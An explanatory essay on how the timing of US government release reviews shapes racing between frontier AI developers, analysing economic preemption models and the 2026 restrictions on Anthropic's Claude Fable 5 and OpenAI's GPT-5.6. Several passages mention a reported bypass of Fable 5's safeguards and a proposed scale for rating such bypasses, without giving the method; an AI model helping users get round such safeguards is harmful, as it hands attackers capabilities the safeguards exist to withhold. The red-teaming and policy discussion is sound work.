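# How the Timing of Government Release Approval Affects the Race Between Frontier AI Developers

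## How an approval date can change a race

Governments decide when drugs, medical devices and investment funds may go on sale. In 2026 the United States began to influence when frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, are released. In June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a government directive led Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 within days of launch, and the White House asked its rival OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Developers of such models compete to be first, so a government that sets their release dates also affects how much being first is worth, and therefore perhaps how hard developers try for it.

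Suppose one developer finishes a model on 1 June and another finishes a comparable model on 1 August. If no government approval is needed, the June developer has the market to itself for two months. Now suppose officials decide when each model may be released, and take the rival's progress into account. They might delay the June model until the August one is finished, or review the August model less strictly because a similar model is already on sale. Do the two developers then race less than before, or more?

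### Gates, lags and the return to being first

A release gate is a review or permission, formal or informal, that a product must clear before its maker sells it or opens it to the public. An informal gate can restrict a release even without legal force. The executive order behind the American reviews, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives officials no authority to require a licence. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputed that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", saying OpenAI needed no such permission. OpenAI had still limited the release. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, was treating the arrangement as licensing in practice, though not in name.

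The approval lag is the time from when a product is ready, or when its maker submits it, until it may go on the market. These starting points can differ because a firm can submit an unfinished product.

The first-mover return is the extra profit or market share a firm gets because it entered before its rivals. It is hard to show that early entry caused the gain, since, as Marvin Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* points out, a pioneer may do well thanks to the same skills that got it there early. Switching costs help a pioneer keep its customers, and so do network effects, where people prefer the product that others already use. Fast technical progress works against a pioneer by giving rivals more chances to overtake it, and followers can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. An AI developer therefore can't count on a large return from being first.

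The return on releasing first includes the sales a firm makes while it has the market alone, which grow with every week of lead, and the share of the market it keeps after rivals arrive. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models only the lasting share. The first firm to release takes a fraction α of the market, between one half and the whole, the other firm takes 1 − α, and a tie splits the market evenly. If α is 0.7, a lead of one day brings the same 70 percent as a lead of a year. Real contests can be less one-sided. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races to publish in structural biology and found that winners got more attention, but losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish.

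Preemption means releasing earlier than planned to get ahead of a rival. The standard economic model comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1985). *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) summarizes its main point, that an advantage to the leader creates a threat of preemption, which pushes everyone to move earlier. In the example, the August developer may prefer to ship a rough model on 31 May rather than a good one two months after its rival. The June developer can anticipate this and ship in mid-May. The release dates keep getting earlier until the model is so rough that leading with it is worth no more than following later with a better one.

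### Two races, and how to tell whether one has slowed

The race discussed so far is the release race, in which developers compete to reach the market first. Developers also compete in a development race to build the more capable system first, whether or not they release it. A developer can benefit from a model before or without releasing it publicly by using it internally, including for AI research. This is called internal deployment.

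Requiring approval before release directly affects only the race to release models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the June restrictions on this ground, because they came just before or after launch and so frontier development continued. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and advises against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too.

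Some reasons to race have nothing to do with sales. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, where an unsafe system would do damage D to everybody. Each developer estimates the probability that it would build the system safely (π_self) and the probability that its rival would (π_rival). A developer that thinks it is the safer of the two has an added incentive to finish first, worth D × (π_self − π_rival). If it estimates 90 percent for itself and 80 percent for its rival, that incentive is worth a tenth of D. Moving a launch from June to September does not change this incentive.

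Four things indicate how hard a firm is racing: its submission date compared with the date it would choose if it had no rival, the quality of what it submits, the money and staff time it spends on safety before submitting, and, for the development race, the speed of its research. The release date alone is a poor guide. Suppose the government imposes a three-month wait, and a developer that had planned to release on 1 June responds by submitting a cruder model on 1 March. The model still comes out on 1 June, even though the developer has raced harder.

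Researchers can measure how racing affects quality where the records are good. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2024) used a public archive of protein structures that scores every entry on objective measures of quality. Scientists finished the most promising tenth of projects over two months faster than the least promising, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Harder problems might explain the lower quality, so Hill and Stein also looked at federally funded groups with less stake in publishing first. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker in those groups, which suggests that competition is the cause. The published version (Hill and Stein, 2025) estimates that improving the rushed structures has cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971.

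### Timing rules that ignore the rival

To compare rules, let a full review take three months and let both models pass.

Under a fixed standard, the government approves a model when its developer supplies the specified evidence, whatever rivals do. If each developer needs three months to satisfy the reviewers, the June model goes on sale on 1 September and the August model on 1 November, so the June developer keeps its two-month lead. If its evidence is poor and it needs five months while its rival needs three, both models come out on 1 November and the lead disappears. A developer that wants to release early therefore has a reason to do its safety work early. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 roughly follows this approach. It would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail tests, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block anything, as the Institute for Security and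 Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

Under a fixed clock, the gate opens, or officials must decide, after a set time. With a three-month clock, the dates are again 1 September and 1 November, and the lead is again two months. But the clock starts at submission, so a developer can gain a month by submitting a month sooner, even if the model is unfinished. Whether that harms anyone depends on whether the developer may keep improving the model during the wait. The American order has a similar feature, a window of up to 30 days in which officials can examine a model before it goes to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that developers enter that window voluntarily, and the order sets no deadline for a verdict.

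A first-come, first-served rule adds a queue. Suppose a single team reviews all the models. It works on the June model until 1 September, then starts on the August model and clears it on 1 December. The first developer's lead has grown from two months to three. The rule is neutral in that officials look only at the order of arrival, but the August developer's approval date depends on whether another developer is ahead of it. Whenever a review takes longer than the gap between two submissions, the queue stretches the gap between their approvals to the length of the review.

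### Three forms of rival-linked gate

A rival-linked gate is one whose date or requirements depend on what competitors have ready or have released. It comes in three main forms.

Officials can also hold a finished product until a rival's is ready and release the two together, which is called simultaneous approval. Suppose the June model passes on 1 September, but officials hold it until the August model passes on 1 November. The June developer gains no lead and loses the two months of sales it would have had under a fixed standard. The August developer loses nothing, and it controls its rival's release date because each week it delays its own model also delays the June model by a week.

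Officials can also apply a lighter review once a comparable product is on sale. Suppose the lighter review takes one month. The June model clears the full review on 1 September, and officials then move the August model to the lighter review, which it clears on 1 October. The June developer's lead is one month, and the August developer reaches the market a month sooner than it would under a fixed standard.

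Officials can also examine the leader more strictly than followers. The June developer, whose model is the most capable at the time, gets the three-month review. The August developer gets a one-month review, and both models go on sale on 1 September. If officials exempt followers altogether, the August model comes out on 1 August, a month ahead of the leader's. The American framework of August 2026 may already contain something close to this exemption. It covers only closed models (those whose makers do not publish the underlying weights) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, and companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports a suggestion that leaving out open models could help firms trying to catch up.

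The last column of the table shows what happens if the June developer hurries a little and finishes on 1 May instead, while its rival's date stays the same.

| Rule | June model on sale | August model on sale | June developer's lead | If the June developer finishes a month earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1 June | 1 August | 2 months | Lead grows to 3 months |
| Fixed standard | 1 September | 1 November | 2 months | Lead grows to 3 months |
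| Fixed clock | 1 September | 1 November | 2 months | Lead grows to 3 months |
| First come, first served | 1 September | 1 December | 3 months | On sale a month sooner, same lead |
| Hold until the rival passes | 1 November | 1 November | None | No change |
| Lighter review after a comparable launch | 1 September | 1 October | 1 month | On sale a month sooner, same lead |
| Stricter review for the leader | 1 September | 1 September | None | Lead grows to 1 month |

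### Why the direction of the effect is not obvious

The hold seems likely to slow the race because it reduces the reward for being first. The June developer gains nothing by finishing early, so it may as well spend the time on testing. The August developer cannot fall behind in the market, so it also has less reason to cut corners.

The lighter review reduces the reason to rush only if it makes the prize for being first smaller. It cuts the June developer's lead from two months to one. If most of the first-mover return comes from sales made while alone on the market, the prize shrinks a lot. If the return comes only from being first, as in Qi's model, a one-month lead is worth as much as a two-month lead, and the developers have as much reason to rush as before.

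Competition for first place in the queue, by contrast, encourages developers to submit early. The August developer is three months behind in the queue. If it submits on 31 May instead, a day before its rival, it clears at the end of August and the June developer waits until the end of November. Submitting two months earlier has turned its three-month lag into a three-month lead. Two developers who are nearly level will compete to submit a day earlier, and the easiest way to gain that day is to submit a less finished model. A government that approves one product at a time can create this contest without meaning to favour anyone.

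A loosening rule can also speed up launches, mainly the follower's. Once the June model is on sale, running a test that officials no longer require would lose the August developer a week of sales, so it has a commercial reason to drop the test and launch. But the same rule can make developers who are nearly level delay, because each would rather let the other go through the full review first and then get the shorter one. *A Reverse War of Attrition* describes contests like this, in which waiting is an advantage for a while but being last carries a penalty. Which effect is stronger depends on how much lighter the second review is and how much launching first is worth.

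Stricter treatment of the leader could similarly ease or intensify the race. It lowers the reward for having the best model, which might reduce competition at the top. But it also gives a developer just behind the frontier two fewer months of scrutiny, and a reason to release quickly while it still counts as a follower.

### What makes another market comparable

AI's own record of release approvals is only a few months long, too short to settle these questions. The request to OpenAI in June 2026 was the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The closest thing to a measurement of approval delays is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases by four companies between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that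 11 percent of the releases reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all, and that the same was true of 7 percent in the United Kingdom. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 late or missing releases to regulation, chiefly data protection law. The study measures how late models reached a market, but not whether any developer sped up or slowed down as a result.

Drugs, devices, vaccines and cryptocurrency funds have longer records, but some are much better evidence than others. A useful case has several competitors with known submission and approval dates, and a measure of quality that does not depend on sales. The firms must also have known the rule in time to react to it. Ideally, a rule or an accident decided who came first, because otherwise the better firm's success looks like a reward for speed, which is Lieberman's problem. It also matters whether a firm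 can improve its product during the review, because Qi's argument that a compulsory wait can lower quality holds only if the product cannot change after submission.

Even in the best cases, a drug company cannot use an unapproved drug to invent the next one, whereas an AI developer can use an unreleased model to develop its successor as soon as the model is finished. Evidence from the older markets therefore applies mostly to the release race.

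## The United States reviews of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and withheld it from general release. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, traces the government's release reviews to that announcement. Until then President Donald Trump had mostly removed AI rules, starting on the first day of his new term, when he revoked a predecessor's order on AI safety.

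Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans by early May. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The Commerce Department also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major new models before and after release.

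### The order of 2 June

Trump cancelled a stricter version of the executive order in May, saying it could hurt American competitiveness, and signed a narrower one on 2 June. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and still an adviser, had negotiated the government testing period down to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Sacks also pushed for the clause stating that the order does not create a mandatory licence.

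Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If it counts, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before passing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

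The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to allow for the access period in their release plans. They interpret the order as providing for a narrow release to partners after that period. The order doesn't limit how long the narrow release lasts.

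Officials had until 1 August to turn these steps into a working framework. They restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before the framework was ready.

### Nineteen days for Fable 5, thirteen for GPT-5.6

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon alerted the administration.

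On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* describes two calls that day between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. After Amodei read the letter and realized the models would have to come offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

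The government let Mythos 5 return to a set of American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July.

OpenAI's delay came before its public launch. On 25 June, news broke that two White House offices had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. The next day, it opened a preview to about 20 of them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post and said the company had planned an open launch that day. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had agreed to a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

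| Restriction | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 offline, until its partial return | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
| Fable 5 offline | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 in limited preview instead of open release | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |

None of these figures is strictly an approval lag. Fable 5 was already on sale when the government stepped in. The GPT-5.6 count starts at OpenAI's planned launch date, but a source told Axios that the company had been discussing the release with officials since before 12 June, so at least 27 days passed between the start of those talks and the public release. It is harder to say when the model was finished. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that one outside tester wrote on launch day of having used it "for months".

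The restrictions also shortened Anthropic's lead. Without them, Fable 5 would have been on general sale for 17 days before GPT-5.6 arrived. It was actually on sale for 11 days, three in June and eight in July. Anthropic stayed ahead because officials also delayed OpenAI. If they had restricted only Anthropic, OpenAI could have launched openly on 26 June, five days before Fable 5 came back.

### Who tested the models and who chose the customers

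The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tested both companies' models, and the NSA joined it in testing Anthropic's. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and, according to an American official who spoke to Axios, hoped to show it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. The agency heads then gave their approval one by one. Staff from the Treasury, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also took part in the technical talks.

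The cyber director's office and the science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Lutnick discussed the model with Altman on 24 June and wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it, according to Axios. OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI ran further tests.

Accounts differ on who picked the preview customers. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement instead described a group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials only received a list. Anthropic states more clearly that it restored Mythos 5 to American organizations after the government approved this.

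### Did officials time the releases by rivals' progress?

The dates look suspicious because a government that wanted to stop either company from getting far ahead might have produced much the same schedule. On 26 June, Mythos 5 returned to selected organizations and GPT-5.6 opened to selected partners. The two developers then reached the general public eight days apart, instead of the planned 17.

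Officials lifted the controls on Fable 5 a week before they approved the release of GPT-5.6, so they did not hold Anthropic back until OpenAI was ready. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 again more than a week before GPT-5.6 came out. One source said OpenAI's talks with the government began before 12 June. If that is right, the government did not begin reviewing GPT-5.6 to offset Fable 5's withdrawal.

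The work on safeguards explains Anthropic's dates fairly well. During the review, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. By Anthropic's figures, it stops the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Since CAISI and the NSA had rejected earlier fixes, the return date seems to have depended at least partly on when Anthropic produced a fix they would accept. If so, the review worked much as it would have under a fixed standard, although nobody had published one.

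Less is public about OpenAI's review. Axios reported that Altman described the exchanges with officials as collaborative, praised the officials' technical abilities and said OpenAI had made "many changes" afterwards. He did not list the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether making them required 13 days.

A shortage of testers might also have spread out the approval dates, though this is conjecture. CAISI had a budget of 10 million dollars a year, and the same few offices were dealing with both companies. If the testers finished with Anthropic on 30 June and then turned to OpenAI, they would have cleared the two models some days apart even if no one had compared the companies' progress.

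Security is a weaker explanation for why officials took no action against another OpenAI model. On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, it scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. OpenAI also announced wider partnerships with organizations in France, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere, while Anthropic could not let any foreign national use its models. The White House did not respond when Axios asked about the difference in treatment.

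Some of the difference may have been justified. Amazon had reported a bypass of Fable 5, and nobody is known to have reported one for GPT-5.5-Cyber. A gap of under two points on one benchmark is also weak evidence of which model is more dangerous. But a source told Axios that the government stepped in on GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability. If that was reason enough to limit a model on 26 June, it is hard to see why the government did not limit GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Mythos 5 on a cyberattack test and was released four days earlier. GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant for security specialists, but that does not seem to explain the difference, since the controls covered Mythos 5 even though it had gone only to trusted partners.

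Politics may have played a part. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying in court to label the company a supply chain risk. Axios also cites reports that personality clashes contributed to the export controls. If hostility affected the decision, Anthropic was treated worse because of who it was, regardless of what OpenAI had ready. That would be favouritism, which can change the order of a race as much as a rival-linked gate can. However, a developer cannot avoid favouritism by finishing later or letting a competitor go first.

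The White House says it did not set a release date. When the restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended, an official told Axios that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request, though the official may have meant only that OpenAI was legally free to refuse.

No public document shows that officials set either company's release date by looking at the other's progress. OpenAI could not observe Anthropic's negotiations, according to a source quoted by Axios, so it probably did not time its own steps by them. The officials who dealt with both companies could have compared them, and perhaps did, but the closeness of the dates isn't enough to establish that they acted on the comparison. That would require an email, a memo or testimony about why they chose those dates.

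### Where comparison with rivals did enter

Rivals' models affected the argument over how dangerous Fable 5 was. Anthropic gave weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, the tasks from Amazon's report and found that many could do what Fable 5 had done. On one task, all eight other models it tried succeeded. Axios reported that cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. If attackers could already get the same help from other models, the bypass had given them little new.

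Anthropic has since included this argument in a proposed common scale for rating how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four criteria is how much the bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools, including other AI models, already allow. The others are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

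If a release gate used the first criterion, its decisions would depend partly on what rivals had released. Suppose a bypass of a new model lets users do something that no other public model can do. The bypass scores high, and officials hold the model back until its developer fixes the problem. Two months later, a competitor releases a model that does the same thing for anyone who asks. The same bypass now scores low, and a third developer whose model has the same weakness might pass. The lighter review after a comparable launch works the same way. The criterion makes sense for security, because a bypass adds little danger if attackers can already get the capability elsewhere. But a developer that expects a rival to release soon would also gain by waiting.

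Anthropic also promised the government more early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and said its own technical staff would work alongside government evaluators. In this respect the promise resembles a stricter review for the leader, because a company that advances the frontier would face this extra testing, while one that only caught up might not.

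The officials who limited GPT-5.6 seem to have used a different test. A source said they acted because the model was about as capable as Mythos, so a developer that caught up with the leader got the same kind of scrutiny. If officials review every model that reaches the level of the June Mythos, the threshold is fixed, and more developers will cross it as they improve. If they instead compare each model with the best one at the time, whether a developer faces review depends on its rivals' progress, and it can avoid review by staying a little behind.

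The August framework's standard of "state-of-the-art" capabilities seems to rise as the best model improves, though sources told Axios that the term has no clear definition. The June order had called for a threshold based on a classified test of cyber capability, which officials could keep fixed as models improved. Until the government publishes the threshold or explains how it will update it, a developer slightly behind the leader cannot know whether it needs to submit its next model.

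### A framework that few developers have read

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House announced on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not describe its contents. The next day more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to look at it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross led the work jointly.

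Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would receive the framework's details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). That may leave gaps in a voluntary scheme. People in the industry told Semafor that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a records request for the framework's text and then a lawsuit, which Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government responded with 132 pages that revealed very little, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. That same month, more than 25 organizations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the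 preview, and the coalition argued that secrecy entrenched the largest labs, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In mid-October, Conner still listed basic questions about the framework as open, including which models it covered and who could read it.

The secrecy matters for the race because a standard can encourage early safety work only if developers know what it requires. A company that has read the framework can start the right tests months before it submits a model, while one that hasn't may learn what evidence officials want only after submitting, when every extra test delays its launch. The informed company will therefore tend to get approval sooner, even if officials treat both companies the same.

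### The dispute over licensing

Critics from different political camps have concluded that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, argued on 26 June that the supposedly voluntary order had created a mandatory approval system. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the Trump administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had.

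The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. Its main argument is that OpenAI may have agreed freely to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market on 12 June, which changed what a government request meant. The think tank accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

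It also warns of favouritism. Without public rules, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Officials could also give one political party early access before an election and refuse the other. The think tank presents both abuses as hypothetical, but cites the long dispute with Anthropic and the president's record of retaliation as evidence that the administration might commit them.

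The administration denies that it licenses AI models. The official who disputed the "green light" for GPT-5.6 also told Axios that the June order bars mandatory licensing and that any testing is voluntary. But the order only stops officials from using one of its sections as authority for a licence, and does not stop them from using other powers. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory system that was not backed by an existing statute or a new law. For Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls instead.

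The White House's position is therefore better supported for OpenAI than for Anthropic. No one has produced a legal order that stopped OpenAI from launching on 26 June. Anthropic, by contrast, was under something very like a licensing requirement, at least from 12 to 30 June, because it could not serve foreign users again until the government acted. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

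Even a voluntary review can affect release plans if refusing it puts a company at a disadvantage. Levi and colleagues point out that the order has no penalty for staying out, but that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it, saying it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). Anthropic wants the process written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers.

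### The testing centre and the autumn releases

CAISI had trouble keeping a leader all year. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Axios reported that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, continued to oversee it. By October CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force".

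The centre's reporting line also changed. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the science office. Two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political appointees would alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence.

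The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Its budget was about an eighth the size of its British counterpart's, the AI Security Institute. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies would not give the institute their new models to test. Conner also asks whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

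It is not publicly known whether the reviews delayed any of the models released in the autumn. In June and July, the companies and their staff talked openly about what the government had asked for, so outsiders could work out how long the delays lasted. Since August, officials have kept the rules private and CAISSI has published no results. Without knowing when developers submitted their models and when officials finished testing them, outsiders cannot tell whether a launch was late because of a review or because the developer needed more time.

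## What models of release races predict

Several economists published mathematical models of AI races in 2026. Until better data on the American reviews are public, these models at least show which assumptions lead to which answers. Most are used to find an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own.

### How a small advantage causes a large rush

In Qi's model, two firms start work at the same moment and each chooses when to release. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A firm that releases at time t earns

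e^(−rt) × q(t) × market share

Here q(t) is the quality of its model and r is the discount rate, which makes later income worth less. As before, the first firm to release gets a market share of α and the second gets 1 − α.

Suppose quality is q(t) = 1 − e^(−t), which starts at zero and approaches 100 percent, and the discount rate r is 0.1. The unit of time is arbitrary. A firm with no rival keeps working until quality growth slows to the discount rate, 10 percent per unit of time. This happens at t = ln 11, or about 2.40, when quality is 91 percent and the whole market is worth about 0.715 to the firm.

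Now add a rival. Once one firm has launched, the other has nothing left to race for, so it also works until 2.40 and earns (1 − α) × 0.715. Leading very early is worse than that, because the model is so poor. Leading becomes exactly as good as following at the time t* that solves

α × e^(−0.1t*) × (1 − e^(−t*)) = (1 − α) × 0.715

Neither firm can safely wait beyond t*, since the other would then gain by jumping in first. One of them therefore launches at t*.

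| Leader's share (α) | Leader's launch | Leader's quality | Follower's launch | Follower's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 91% | 2.40 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 51% | 2.40 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 32% | 2.40 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 18% | 2.40 | 91% |

A 60–40 split is enough to cut the leader's development time by 70 percent. The firms' indifference to public harm has a much smaller effect. When Qi adds a social cost for low quality, the best launch time for society is 2.64, only slightly later than a lone firm would choose.

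Qi states that both firms launch together at t*, and takes the cluster of frontier releases in November 2025 as confirmation, but the equations do not support this. With α at 0.7, a firm that launches at the same time as its rival, at 0.38, earns about 0.15, while a firm that lets its rival launch first and waits until 2.40 earns about 0.21. The model therefore predicts that one firm launches a crude product early and the other launches much later, so the November cluster needs another explanation.

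More competitors make the rush worse. If two followers split the remaining 30 percent, the leader launches at 0.17 instead of 0.38. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) describes a different model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which market structure also affects how firms divide resources between speed and safety.

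Firms have the most reason to rush when they are nearly level. A slower rival should let the leader wait longer, because the leader only has to launch just before the rival would be willing to. If the rival develops at half the leader's speed, that moment comes at about 0.62, and the leader can launch at 46 percent quality. Qi disagrees, arguing that a slower rival makes the leader hurry more.

### Approving both at once, and the power to hold up a rival

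Simultaneous approval sets α to one half. The two sides of the equation then match only at 2.40, so preemption disappears and both AI models launch at 91 percent quality. No other timing rule in the race model reduces preemption as much.

The result is less attractive when one firm is slower. A firm working at half speed would choose to launch at about 3.58, and the faster firm has to wait for it. The wait reduces the faster firm's payoff by about 5 percent if it can keep improving its model, and 11 percent if it cannot.

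The slower firm may also have a reason to stall if it still sells an older model and will lose those sales when the new models launch. If the older model earns 80 percent of the most that half of the new market could bring in, the firm will delay submitting until about time 6.8. If the older model earns as much as the new one ever could, the firm will never submit, and its rival will never launch.

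Officials could limit this power by holding the first model for a short fixed period and then releasing it whether or not a rival is ready. Even a short hold can still remove the reason to rush, provided that rivals learn of submissions and can respond in time. A rival of equal speed that sees the submission can submit before the period ends and share the launch date. It would let the first firm launch alone only if the launch came so early that following with a better model was worth more. With α at 0.7, that means a launch before about 0.61. The early firm would then earn at most 0.30, less than the 0.36 it gets if both wait until 2.40.

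A lighter review after a comparable launch changes much less. It makes following slightly more attractive because the follower earns its income sooner. If the lighter review saves the follower a full unit of time, the leader's submission moves only from 0.38 to 0.44. A stricter review for the leader could matter more, because a rival that submits just afterwards and skips the extra wait could launch first and take the larger share. Each firm would then prefer to submit second, so both might wait for the other to submit.

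### Do mandatory delays backfire?

Qi claims that a compulsory wait before release makes models worse. In this version of the game, a firm stops work on its model when it submits it, and the model launches after a delay. Qi concludes that firms submit earlier by the full length of the delay, so the launch date stays the same and quality falls.

The proof does not establish this. With the delay, a leader earns

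α × e^(−r(s + d)) × q(s)

The follower's payoff contains the same factor, e^(−rd), so the delay shrinks both payoffs in the same proportion. Qi divides out that factor and correctly says that the original condition remains, and its solution is t*. Firms should therefore submit at t* and launch at t* + d, but Qi writes that they submit at t* − d. The mistake seems to come from treating t* as the launch date, although quality now depends on the submission date.

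If firms can keep working during the wait, they submit earlier but launch when they otherwise would have, so the earlier submission does no harm. Each firm's payoff depends only on its launch date and its quality on that date, as in the game without a delay. The table uses an α of 0.7 and a delay of 0.2.

| Case | Leader submits | Leader launches | Quality at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.38 | 0.38 | 32% |
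| Work stops, as Qi concludes | 0.18 | 0.38 | 17% |
| Work stops, as the equations imply | 0.38 | 0.58 | 32% |
| Work continues | 0.18 | 0.38 | 32% |

A longer delay can improve quality if developers keep working during it, because it sets a minimum development time. With a delay of 1, nobody can launch before time 1, and quality by then is 63 percent.

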